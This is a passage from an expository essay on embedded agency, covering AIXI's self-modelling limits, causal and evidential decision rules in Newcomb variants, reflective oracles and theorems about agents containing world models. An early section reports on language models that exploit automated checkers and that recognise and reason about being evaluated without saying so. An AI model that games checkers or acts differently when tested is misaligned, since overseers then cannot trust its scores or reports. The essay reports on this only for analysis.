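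The drawback is that everything relevant to the agent's choice has to fit through the same channel. Changes to the format of a prompt or to how the software stores memories can change behaviour even if the task stays the same, and badly designed software can hide a model's abilities. The reasoning that passes through the channel may look like an explanation of the answer without matching the computation that produced it. A model that has learned mostly from records of other people's actions may also predict the results of its own actions poorly.

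It also becomes less clear what training has designed. The surrounding software is part of the environment for engineers who adjust only the model, but part of the agent for a customer who uses the finished product. In Demski's terms, the same model with different software can be a different decision procedure, since it may act differently at the same decision-point. A test with one version of the software may not predict the model's behaviour with another.

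Companies increasingly train models on long tasks with tools. The models learn when to stop, which tool to use and how to recover from errors, so engineers write fewer of these rules into the surrounding software. This makes agents less sensitive to the details of that software, but it also leaves fewer decisions that engineers can inspect.

### Training within the agent's reach

Training is fully outside the agent only if the agent can't affect how its behaviour is scored and acts the same way whether or not it is being tested. Neither condition holds reliably. Companies train many models on problems whose answers a program can check, and according to *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, this can teach a model to exploit the checker instead of solving the problem. For example, a model asked to find a rule for which plants are toxic may submit a list of the toxic ones, which passes a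 simple check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also reports that the models show awareness of being evaluated and reason about being graded at significant rates, and that they don't always put this awareness into words. Awareness of the grader increased during training and was lower in settings that resembled ordinary use. A policy can respond differently to situations that look like tests and situations that don't, so a designer who sees only the tests scores only part of the policy.

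## Agents whose model of the world includes themselves

A language model that behaves differently during tests is responding to a fact about its own situation, although nobody gave it a theory of itself. Some theorists have tried to write such a theory by describing an ideal agent whose model of the world includes the agent, so that it predicts its own actions along with everything else. Most of this work starts from AIXI, because it is fairly clear what AIXI can learn and why it can't learn about itself.

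### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is an environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the right value but may never reveal how close they are. A weighted average of all these hypotheses has the same property, so the predictor inside AIXI is itself one of the hypotheses. AIXI as a whole is not, because it also has to find the action with the highest value. While the estimates for two actions can both still rise, a program can't determine which action is better, because the lower estimate may later exceed the higher one.

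None of the environments AIXI considers contains AIXI itself, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. For the same reason, none contains another agent like it, so when two AIXI agents play a game, neither considers an environment that contains its actual opponent.

Meulemans and colleagues describe what the agent loses as a result. *Realizability*, which game theorists call having a grain of truth, is the condition that the agent gives positive prior weight to its true environment. If the condition holds, the agent's predictions about the whole future converge to the true probabilities, even if the environment is unstable or contains other agents that are learning. The agent's expected total prediction error is also at most −log w, where w is the prior weight of the true environment. If w is 1/1,024, for example, the limit is 10 bits, however long the agent lives. An agent that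 gives its true environment no weight has neither guarantee, though it may still predict well.

Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't help much when the environment contains another learner. Suppose two players each have a list of policies the other might be following, and each plays the best reply to its beliefs. If the first player's policy isn't on the second player's list, a designer can add it. But this changes the second player's beliefs, so its best reply may become a policy that isn't on the first player's list. Adding that policy may change the first player's reply, and so on. The designer needs a list that already contains the best replies of players who use it. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by switching alone, if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player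 gives some probability to the other's actual policy. Finding a large list that contains the best replies of its users turned out to be hard.

### Evidence from the next act or from the whole policy

An agent given an accurate model that includes itself still has to decide what its own actions are evidence of. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study this question for agents that act many times. In their model, the environment has a hidden state s, which contains information about the agent that the agent can't see. This state may influence both the agent's actions and its observations. In Newcomb's problem, for example, s is the content of the opaque box, and the model links a full box with agents who take only that box. The model has to give every action a nonzero probability, which avoids the 0/0 that arose for the agent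 with the two bills.

Let h be the history so far, a the next action, e the next observation and π the agent's policy from now on. The agent can predict e in three ways:

causal: Σ P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a)

next-action evidential: Σ P(s | h, a) × P(e | s, h, a)

whole-policy evidential: Σ P(s | h, π) × P(e | s, h, π)

Each sum is over the hidden states. The causal agent learns about s from its past actions but not from the one it is considering. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal agent's rule can be extended over time in only one way. Fixing all its later actions from outside gives the agent no more evidence than fixing only the next one, so both lead to the same prediction.

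The two evidential rules come apart in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and the agent starts out thinking that the box is equally likely to be full or empty. These are the values, in dollars, that each rule gives to four policies:

| Policy | Next-action evidential | Whole-policy evidential | Causal |
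|---|---|---|---|
| look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

In the first row, when the next-action agent considers looking, it conditions only on the act of looking, which is no evidence about the box, so it expects to find the box full half the time. The whole-policy agent also conditions on its plan to take one box afterwards. The box is full 99 percent of the time given that plan, so the agent expects to find the million.

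A designer who could install the policy would also calculate $990,000. But the whole-policy agent would abandon the policy after seeing the money, because taking both boxes would then be worth $1,000 more. Everitt and colleagues allow an agent to adopt only policies it will still want to follow at every later step, so both evidential agents take one box without looking. An updateless agent could look without risk because it would stick to the policy.

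The values in the causal column differ most from what a designer would find. The causal agent values taking both boxes at $501,000, although agents who do so average $11,000. In another version, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The causal agent signs, because the predictor will then expect one-boxing and the agent will end up with $700,000. If the contract cost $600,000, the same agent would decline it, since the $400,000 left over is less than the $501,000 it expects without a contract, and would then average $11,000.

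Everitt and colleagues also give an example in which the two evidential agents act differently. Half of all agents carry a parasite that makes them fond of cats. An agent can lose 4 units of utility by seeing a doctor who cures the infection, or stay at home and lose 10 if it is infected. Healthy agents who stay at home always meet a kitten, and infected ones meet a kitten one time in five. Petting the kitten gains 1 unit, but infected agents pet it 80 percent of the time and healthy ones 20 percent. Petting is therefore evidence of infection, so an evidential agent that meets a kitten leaves it alone. The next-action agent gives staying at home a value of −4.3 and goes to the doctor. The whole-policy agent takes its intention not to pet the kitten as evidence that it is healthy, gives staying at home a value of −3.5, and doesn't go.

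However, this result depends on the requirement that every agent act twice. An infected agent that meets no kitten still makes a second choice, which has no effect and is modelled as a coin toss. Conditioning on the whole policy includes conditioning on this toss, which halves the weight of the case in which the agent is ill and meets no kitten. If we remove the toss, staying at home is worth −5.1 and the whole-policy agent sees the doctor too. The whole-policy rule conditions on the acts that the policy produces in each possible history. An agent that meets no kitten has no chance to leave one alone, so its disposition to do so never counts as evidence in that history. The rule therefore only partly fits Everitt and colleagues' description of it as updating on "the kind of agent I am".

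The designer of these agents supplies the whole model, the utilities and each agent's lifespan. The designer also decides which uncertain facts belong in the hidden state and which are later chance events. Treating them all as later chance events changes nothing for the evidential agents, but it makes the causal agent behave like the next-action evidential agent. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for making this choice. They add that their agents still don't fully model themselves, because a causal graph leaves out the logical connection between two copies of the same program.

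### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct way to include AIXI in its own model and let it learn the rest. Ordinary AIXI uses hypotheses that take its actions as given and predict only its observations. *Joint AIXI* uses hypotheses that predict the whole history, as if one program generated both the actions and the observations. It mixes all such hypotheses with fixed prior weights and conditions on each action it might take. Conditioning on an action raises the weight of hypotheses that gave it a higher probability, so joint AIXI follows the next-action evidential rule.

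The actions come from joint AIXI, which is harder to compute than its hypotheses, so realizability fails here too. Wyeth and Hutter found few useful guarantees about the actions, so they assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks them, and ask whether the mixture still learns to predict the observations.

Joint AIXI can fail even in a trivial environment that returns each action as the observation. For some sequences of actions, the probability its mixture gives to the next observation matching the action does not converge to 1, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct observations falls to zero. AIXI's ordinary mixture avoids this problem because its hypotheses don't have to predict actions, so no sequence of actions can reduce the fixed weight it gives the copying environment at the start. Joint AIXI's hypotheses do have to predict actions, and no program can produce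 the sequences that cause the failure.

The universal mixture normally reserves some probability for the history breaking off, because some programs stop or run forever without producing more output. If a designer removes this reserve and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, the mixture learns to predict every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. This works because a program can calculate the next observation in such an environment from the history, and the rescaled mixture eventually learns any regularity of that kind.

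Together, the two results show that the original mixture failed in the copying environment because it kept predicting no observation at all, rather than the wrong observation, since rescaling fixes the problem. This makes the failure look less serious, although Wyeth and Hutter doubt that rescaling would also work in environments that involve chance. They also stress that joint AIXI may never choose the adversary's actions, so nobody knows whether it would behave badly in practice.

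The designer still supplies the prior weights and a reward that arrives with each observation. Wyeth and Hutter also mention, but don't develop, a variant that scores each hypothesis only by how well it has predicted past observations. Up to a constant factor, this variant gives every sequence of observations at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture does, so it can't fail on the copying environment in the same way. It seems to combine evidential and causal reasoning.

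### A mixture over whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues also have the agent predict its own actions, but they choose the class of hypotheses so that realizability can hold. Each hypothesis is one of their "universes", which include the agent's policy. If λ is a universe and w(λ) is its prior weight, the agent's mixture ρ is

ρ(history) = Σ w(λ) × λ(history)

The mixture splits into a *self-model*, which is the probability of each next action given the history, and an *environment model*, which is the probability of each next observation given the history and the next action. The agent uses both actions and observations to update the mixture's weights.

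The ideal version of this agent chooses without using its self-model. It uses the next-action evidential rule to find the policy with the highest expected reward according to the environment model. Every history must have nonzero probability under ρ, or the agent couldn't evaluate actions it expects not to take. If realizability also holds, the self-model still learns to predict what the agent does.

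A version that needs less computation does use the self-model. It plans a fixed number of steps ahead and assumes that afterwards it will act as the self-model predicts. The hope is that once the self-model has learned to predict an agent that plans one step ahead, planning one more step on top of that amounts to planning two steps, and so on. In 2023, Elliot Catt and co-authors proposed an agent of this type called Self-AIXI, which keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. They conjectured that a condition that makes it an optimal planner holds for all reasonable classes of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disprove this. For some priors that favour simplicity, an agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead never reaches the best policy, even though its model contains the truth. It can correctly predict its own poor choices and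 still keep making them. An agent that plans further ahead over time avoids this problem.

Putting the agent into the model doesn't change its behaviour by itself. Each universe combines a policy π with an environment ν. If the prior treats these as independent, so that w(λ) = w(π) × w(ν), the agent acts exactly as a dualistic agent would. Its behaviour can differ only if its own policy is evidence about the environment, for example because another agent runs the same program. Meulemans and colleagues measure this connection by

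log [w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν))]

Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.1 to having a certain policy, 0.1 to facing an opponent with that policy, and 0.05 to both at once. If the two were independent, their joint probability would be 0.01. The actual joint probability is five times as high, so the measure is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If both are true, the limit on the agent's total prediction error falls by the same amount.

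They argue that such a connection follows from preferring simple hypotheses. A description of a universe with two identical agents needs to include their program only once, so it is shorter than a description of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. They prove that a universal prior based on program length always connects the agent's policy with its environment, whichever universal computer is used to measure the length. But the theorem doesn't show that the connection is strong enough to affect any particular decision.

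### How two copies come to cooperate

One of their examples shows how strong the connection has to be. Two copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Neither agent knows that the other is a copy, but each assigns a prior probability of α to that possibility and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is drawn independently from the same list as its own.

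If the other player is a copy, cooperating is worth 1 more than defecting, because both will do the same thing. If the other player is independent, defecting is worth 1 more, whatever that player does. The agent therefore cooperates exactly when it thinks the other is more likely to be a copy than not.

Both agents follow the same rule, so their moves always match, and every match is evidence that they are copies. Let m be the probability that an independently chosen policy would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection, the probability that the other player is a copy is

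α / (α + (1 − α) × m)

For illustration, let α be 0.2 and let m fall as follows:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. They come to trust each other by defecting at the same time. If m had never dropped below 0.25, they would have defected forever.

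Meulemans and colleagues generalise this with a new kind of equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent follows the policy that is best according to its own beliefs, and observes nothing that contradicts them. They prove that their ideal agents get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games. The proof assumes that the agents' mixtures contain the truth and give every history nonzero probability, that every agent sees all past moves, and that each agent knows its own payoffs. If the agents also share the same mixture, they approach an *embedded equilibrium*, in which they agree about what each would do if another acted differently. Mutual cooperation between copies can be an equilibrium of either kind, but it is never a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, because Nash's definition holds the other player's act fixed.

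These equilibria can involve cooperation, but mutual defection can also be one. If the agents also have to learn their rewards, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for *some* beliefs. For example, an agent that is certain any change in its behaviour would be a catastrophe will never make one, so it will never find out that it was wrong. We learn more about whether agents will cooperate from their priors than from the fact that they are in equilibrium.

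An agent can cooperate in this way even without including itself in its model. Meulemans and colleagues describe a dualistic agent that gives some weight to an environment that copies its actions. With the same prior weight, this agent also ends up cooperating with its twin. It falsely believes that its own cooperation *causes* the other player to cooperate, but the mistake doesn't show in its moves.

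### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

The convergence results are useful only if some large class of universes contains the agents that reason about it. To study problems that no program can solve, computer scientists imagine an *oracle*, a device that supplies the answers. But answering questions about machines that use an ordinary oracle may require a stronger oracle, and answering questions about machines that use that one may require a stronger one still. An agent that predicted others this way would need a stronger oracle than theirs, so two agents couldn't predict each other.

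A *reflective oracle* avoids this hierarchy by answering questions about machines that use the same oracle. Each question has the form "is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?" A machine could ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes or always answering no would therefore be wrong. To avoid this contradiction, the oracle is allowed to answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. If it answers yes or no with equal probability, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed.

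Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. An agent with one can find its best action by asking the oracle questions, so it needs no more computing power than the agents it predicts. In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to build a class of environments, some of which contain AIXI-like agents that reason about the same class. They also showed that a program can approximate at least one reflective oracle by making guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, although nobody can tell when they have settled. In 2025, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor applied reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, so that its beliefs about its own policy could include its actual policy. Meulemans and colleagues extend the method to agents that use a single mixture over whole universes.

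Meulemans and colleagues also construct an oracle that answers questions about the agent's own mixture ρ instead of about individual machines. This is closer to how a trained prediction model works, and it avoids assigning an arbitrary output to machines that run forever, as reflective oracles do. But every agent that uses it must have the same prior, and each agent can only approximate the ideal one because it may ask only a limited number of questions per action.

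Wyeth and Hutter think that AIXI with a reflective oracle is an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agency. It removes the reason for treating the agent's own actions as an adversary's, and it is easier to approximate than ordinary AIXI has been shown to be. Its main limitation, which they consider serious, is that the agent still has unlimited computing power. This makes it unclear how the agent would think about improving itself. It also means that the agent is smaller than its world only in being part of it, whereas Emmy couldn't hold a full model of her world.

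### What the designer still supplies

To build the agent that Meulemans and colleagues describe, a designer would have to choose its oracle, which determines the class of universes. They would also have to choose the prior, the universal computer used to measure simplicity, and the code that turns actions and observations into bits, which affects the agent's predictions. The reward is part of what the agent observes, so Soares's objection about putting a photograph in front of the camera still applies.

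Some of the Cartesian boundary remains too. The theorems describe a world made by joining the agent's policy to an environment, in which the policy runs as designed. A hypothesis can include the possibility that the universe stops, and the agent with it. But the theorems don't cover an environment that rewrites the agent's program and leaves it running, which Orseau and Ring's framework allows.

An embedded agent's policy depends on its prior and is also part of the universe, so a designer who changes the prior also changes the facts the agent has to learn. For a dualistic agent, changing the prior changes what the agent believes and does, but not the environment it is trying to learn about.

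Suppose that m in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma never falls below 0.15, because 15 percent of policies, by prior weight, defect forever against a defector. Two copies with α = 0.2 will cooperate after a few rounds and then each get 2 per round. Two copies with α = 0.1 will never think it more likely than not that they are copies, so they will defect forever and each get 1 per round. A designer who tried both values would choose 0.2. The agents with α = 0.1 can't make that comparison, and nothing they observe will prompt them to, because each predicts with growing confidence that the other will defect and is right every time.

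## Whether success across many dilemmas requires self-knowledge

A designer who makes two copies start out 20 percent confident that they are copies, instead of 10 percent, puts something into them that suits their situation, and one could say that they embed an insight about themselves. "Embed" might mean at least three things here:

- *Fit*. What the agent does suits the fact. A plant that flowers late fits a valley with frequent frosts.
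- *Encoding*. Someone who knew everything the agent would do could work out the fact from it. The siblings in Alger and Weibull's model encode their chance of sharing a preference, because the size of their contribution reveals it.
- *Use*. The agent takes in the fact and would act differently if the fact changed. Those siblings don't use the fact, since their descendants go on contributing just as much to projects with strangers.

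Self-knowledge in the ordinary sense requires using what one knows about oneself to decide how to act. If someone was brought up to write shopping lists, their habit suits a bad memory whether or not they have one. Someone who writes lists because they know they forget things would stop if their memory improved.

### A predictor whose accuracy varies

A version of Newcomb's problem gives a simple argument that success sometimes requires use. Let p be the probability that the predictor forecasts the agent's act correctly, whichever act it is. The expected winnings, as an evidential agent or a designer would calculate them, are

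one box: p × $1,000,000

both boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking one box is better only if p is above 0.5005.

| p | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.3 | $300,000 | $701,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, the best choice depends on p, the probability that the predictor is right. At a p of 0.99, an agent that always takes both boxes gets $979,000 less on average than one that always takes one box. At 0.5, it gets $1,000 more. An agent that scores best at every p must therefore respond to p, which is partly a fact about the agent, since the same predictor will be right less often about an erratic agent than about a steady one.

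This argument depends on scoring whole policies, as a designer does. A causal theorist prefers taking both boxes at every p, so a causal agent can ignore p and lose nothing by its own standard. The argument also requires that the agent can learn p, either by being told it or by seeing the predictor's record. An agent that can't find out p can only choose the act that is better for the average p.

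The gain from knowing a predictor's accuracy, p, may be tiny. Suppose half of all predictors have p = 0.99 and the other half have p = 0.5. An agent that always takes one box averages $745,000, and an agent that responds to p averages $745,500. If a designer accepts any agent within 0.1 percent of the best, the fixed one-boxer passes. If the second half have p = 0.3 instead, the averages are $645,000 and $845,500, and the fixed one-boxer fails because it falls about 24 percent short. How strongly success selects for self-knowledge therefore depends on which dilemmas the agent faces and how much a mistake reduces the payoff.

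An observer can also find out what value of p an agent is acting on. If the transparent box holds s dollars instead of $1,000, taking one box is better when

p > 1/2 + s / $2,000,000

If the agent takes one box when s is below $800,000 and both when s is higher, it is acting as if p were 0.9. Several theorems about what capable agents must contain also rely on varying a choice until the agent switches.

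### Reading a model of the world off an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that makes one decision in an environment of variables that affect each other. They change the environment, for example by fixing the value of one variable, and tell the agent what they changed. They prove that if the agent chooses optimally after every such change, its choices determine the correct causal model of everything that affects its utility.

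For example, suppose an agent gains 3 by carrying an umbrella if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't. An observer wants to infer the probability of rain, r, from the agent's behaviour alone. The observer tells the agent that with probability q somebody will force the weather to be dry, and that otherwise the weather will take its course. Rain then has probability (1 − q)r, and the umbrella is worth carrying if that is above 1/4. If the agent stops carrying it when q reaches 1/2, r must be 1/2.

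The model has to be causal because correlations stop holding when somebody interferes. An agent that carries an umbrella whenever the barometer falls must stop doing so after hearing that someone has tampered with the barometer. An agent that knew only that low readings and rain go together wouldn't know to stop.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent copes with a very wide range of changes, including random mixtures of them.
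- The best choice depends on what the environment is like.
- The agent's decision has no influence on the environment. Richens and Everitt think they could relax this, since it mainly simplifies the proofs.
- None of the changes interferes with the decision itself, although some may hide information from the agent.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one where a variable affects only how spread out the results are and not their average.

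A nearly optimal agent encodes an approximate model. If the agent's expected utility may fall short of the best by as much as δ, the error in the model grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. With δ = 0.1, the agent with the umbrella might switch anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, and the observer would estimate r to be between 0.45 and 0.56. The recovered model may omit weak causal links.

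*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that act many times. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can see, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent receives a goal of up to n steps, or a choice between such goals, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance.

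For example, suppose a button opens a door 30 percent of the time. An observer asks a robot to move left or right and then press the button ten times. Moving left commits the robot to the door opening at most k times, and moving right commits it to the door opening more than k times. If the robot always picks the more likely option, it moves right for k = 2 and left for k = 3. The observer can then infer that the button works between about 26 and 36 percent of the time, and can narrow this range by asking for more presses.

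If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the observer's estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. Even if an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent, it encodes P to within about 0.02, provided it achieves that rate on every goal of up to 10,001 steps. But agents that are competent only at reaching a state on the next step needn't encode anything about these probabilities.

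Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the formula guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered model's average error still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the formula would suggest.

These theorems support the claim that an agent's policy encodes a world model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it, and that they can't draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows. Others use the term "world model" even more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model.

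Both theorems also assume a Cartesian boundary. In the first, nothing about the agent can affect the environment. The second uses reinforcement learning's standard model of environments, which excludes a predictor who knows the policy. The states also exclude the agent's own machinery. If they included it, the agent couldn't store a full model of its environment. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions already has 2,000 transition probabilities, and the number grows with the square of the number of states. An agent much smaller than its world can't encode them all, so by Richens and colleagues' theorem it can't be competent at every long goal in that world. *The World Is Bigger!* concludes that such an agent should keep updating an approximate solution instead of looking for a permanent one.

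### Bets, memory and unknown predictors

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and can't fully see their environment, as long as δ is below 1/2. At 1/2, an agent could choose between the two options by tossing a coin and reveal nothing. The result holds even for an agent that sees nothing. Such an agent needs to know the probabilities to make its first move, but after that it can move at random until it has completed the attempts, since there is no time limit. Cifuentes points out that it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has.

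Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that the agent do well on average over a set of bets about what will follow a sequence of actions. If two histories call for opposite bets, and neither bet is close to even, an agent whose memory does not distinguish them must lose on at least one. A single bet at even odds reveals only whether the agent puts a probability above or below one half. To recover the probability itself, an observer has to offer the same bet at many odds, as the observer of Newcomb's problem had to vary s. Nayebi also stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its tasks never test. For example, an agent that only meets predictors with p = 0.99 does not need to represent p.

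The theorem closest to the example with varying p comes from Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*. Their agent may be in any of several environments, and nobody tells it which one. Suppose that two of these environments lead through the same state but require different actions there. If the agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory on reaching that state must differ between them. "Nearly" means that the agent's shortfall is less than

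1/2 × (chance of reaching the state) × (discount for delay) × (cost of a wrong action)

Suppose the two environments are predictors with p = 0.99 and p = 0.5, and the agent can watch the predictor work before choosing between the boxes. The smaller of the two costs of a wrong action is $1,000, so the limit is $500 if the agent is sure to reach the boxes and delay hardly matters. An agent that comes within $500 of the best result against both predictors must remember something that distinguishes them. The limit is lower than it needs to be, because an agent without any such memory can't do better than taking one box 979 times in 980, which leaves it about $999 short of the best result against each predictor.

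Applied this way, the theorem shows what an agent must remember only after someone has chosen how to score it, and causal and evidential theorists will score it differently. Yamin and colleagues define the result of an action causally, as what follows when something sets the action from outside. By that definition, taking both boxes is best against every predictor, so the agent doesn't need to remember which one it met. The designer gets a different answer only by scoring each choice by the average winnings of the agents who made it, as if the choice had produced the money.

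### What a theorem about the self would need

The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe have a self-model because their designers put one in. To prove that success requires self-knowledge, a theorem would have to start from an agent's success and derive the self-model.

A theorem that success across many dilemmas requires self-knowledge would have to show that the agent uses facts about itself. Showing that its policy encodes those facts would be trivial, because every policy does. Someone with a complete list of what a rock does in every situation can predict the rock perfectly. Recovering the probability of rain from a person's choices about carrying an umbrella is not trivial, because the rain is not part of the policy.

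To test whether an agent uses a fact about itself, a designer can hold the agent fixed, vary the fact and see whether the agent's action changes. This works for facts about how the agent relates to its surroundings, such as the predictor's accuracy, the number of copies running or the heat its hardware gives off. It is harder to vary the agent's own program, because a different program is a different agent. The designer would then be comparing two agents, each of which might succeed in its own case without using any knowledge of itself.

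A program can use a fact about itself without recognising it as one. The rule "take one box if p is above 0.5005, otherwise take both" scores best at every p, but a program consisting of that rule would act the same way if p measured something unrelated to the agent, such as humidity. Recognising that p is a fact about this agent, and that it matters, happened before the program received the number.

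A more demanding test would make the agent find out which facts apply to it. Suppose a predictor has a copy of every program running in one building and forecasts those programs correctly 99 percent of the time, but can only guess about programs in another building. The same program runs in both. A designer can't solve this by hard-coding the right act, because the right act differs between the two runs. The program has to find out where it is and infer from that how predictable it is. Success therefore requires the program to use a fact about its own situation, although it still need not represent anything else about itself.

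The set of dilemmas also needs limits. Orseau and Ring showed that no agent is best in every environment, since an environment can punish a particular program. A theorem therefore has to exclude such environments or give them little weight. If the theorem excludes too much, it may leave only dilemmas that a fixed rule can handle.

### Success with very little inside

Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The best-known version comes from John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). Suppose a system reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states. Wentworth would like a proof that such a system very probably contains a model of the world and a separate search process that takes a goal and returns a plan. Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a precise statement and a proof. *Agent structure problem*,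 by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, still describes the claim as a "pre-formal conjecture".

Wentworth doesn't accept proofs that a system merely behaves *as if* it had these parts, and he wouldn't accept a proof that assumes an environment without hidden states. Richens and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't solve his problem, because it assumes that the agent sees the whole state, and the model is inferred from the agent's behaviour without being located inside the agent.

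The standard counterexample is a lookup table, which lists the right output for every input. A large enough table can pass any finite set of tests. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) shows that an observer can use a program's length to rule out a table, because a table, unlike a rule, grows with the number of tests. If a program gives the right answer in Newcomb's problem for 1,000 values of p, half of which call for one-boxing and half for two-boxing, the best-compressed table of its answers takes up about 13,000 bits, so a shorter program must be doing something other than looking up answers.

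But "something else" may be a one-line rule of a few hundred bits, with no model of the world and no search. Many tasks have shortcuts of this kind. A robot that keeps one hand on the wall will get out of any maze that has no loops, without knowing the layout. Its success in thousands of different mazes is evidence that the rule works for mazes, but not that the robot maps them.

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint imagines a person who finds a security hole and programs a computer to wait a day and then take over other machines on the internet. The plan and the model of the world are the programmer's, and the computer just runs the script, though to an outsider it might seem to be carrying out a plan. Another commenter replies that the script works only until someone patches the hole, whereas a system with its own model could look for another. A commenter on the same post suggests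 testing a thermostat by asking whether it could keep a room warm while a hostile civilisation tried to cool it. This seems like the right kind of test, because an opponent who keeps inventing new obstacles will eventually invent one the maker didn't prepare for.

Flint also doubts that a capable system must keep its model and its search apart. A program could repeatedly sample possible worlds, check how well each agrees with the evidence, and adjust its plan slightly after each one. It would eventually arrive at the same plan as a program that first worked out what the world was like, but its memory would never hold an overall picture of the world. If Flint is right, an agent might use a fact about itself without having a part that an engineer could label as its self-model. Sampling this way takes more computation, which is a reason to expect separate parts in practice, though nobody has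 proved that the most efficient program must have them.

### Programs that read each other

Facts about a program's own text matter most in a program tournament, where every program can read its opponent's code before it chooses. Demski's test of decision procedures doesn't allow players to read each other's code. In an example Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

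One well-known type of entrant, which we can call a copy-matcher, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No defector can exploit it, but it defects against a copy that has one extra space. Another type, a proof-searcher, looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. If two proof-searchers play each other and search for long enough, a proof that they both cooperate would make them both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. They therefore cooperate even if different people wrote the two programs in different ways.

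Suppose the field consists of two differently worded copy-matchers, two differently worded proof-searchers and a program that always defects. Each program plays every other program and a copy of itself. The table gives the total score of one program of each type when zero, one or two programs that always cooperate are added to the field.

| Added cooperators | Copy-matcher | Proof-searcher | Defector |
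|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 | 11 |

The proof-searcher wins in the first field because it recognises the reworded version of itself. It falls behind the copy-matcher when enough of the other programs are easy to exploit, because it cooperates with them and the copy-matcher doesn't. So the most useful kind of self-knowledge depends on which other programs have entered.

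Copy-matchers and proof-searchers both need a description of their own code. The copy-matcher compares its opponent's code with that description. The proof-searcher needs it to state the claim it tries to prove, that the opponent will cooperate with *this* program. These examples don't show that every successful entrant needs such a description. The defector has none and ties with the proof-searcher in the last field. A program could also cooperate with any opponent whose code contains an agreed phrase, which would work as well as matching the whole text until someone wrote a defector containing the phrase.

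A program can also rely on an inaccurate description of its own code. Suppose one copy-matcher stores a description of itself, while another reads its current code from the machine. If a programmer edits both but forgets to update the stored description, the first will cooperate with its old version and defect against its new copies, while the second will recognise its new copies. Before the edit, both programs cooperated with their own exact copies and defected against all other programs, so their moves in a tournament wouldn't have shown which one could detect a change in its own code.

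### Who adapts, the maker or the thing made

An edit of this kind tests where an agent's fit comes from. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) generalises such tests, identifying the agents in a system from the results of interventions. In Richens and Everitt's summary, agents would change their behaviour if they knew that the consequences of their actions had changed.

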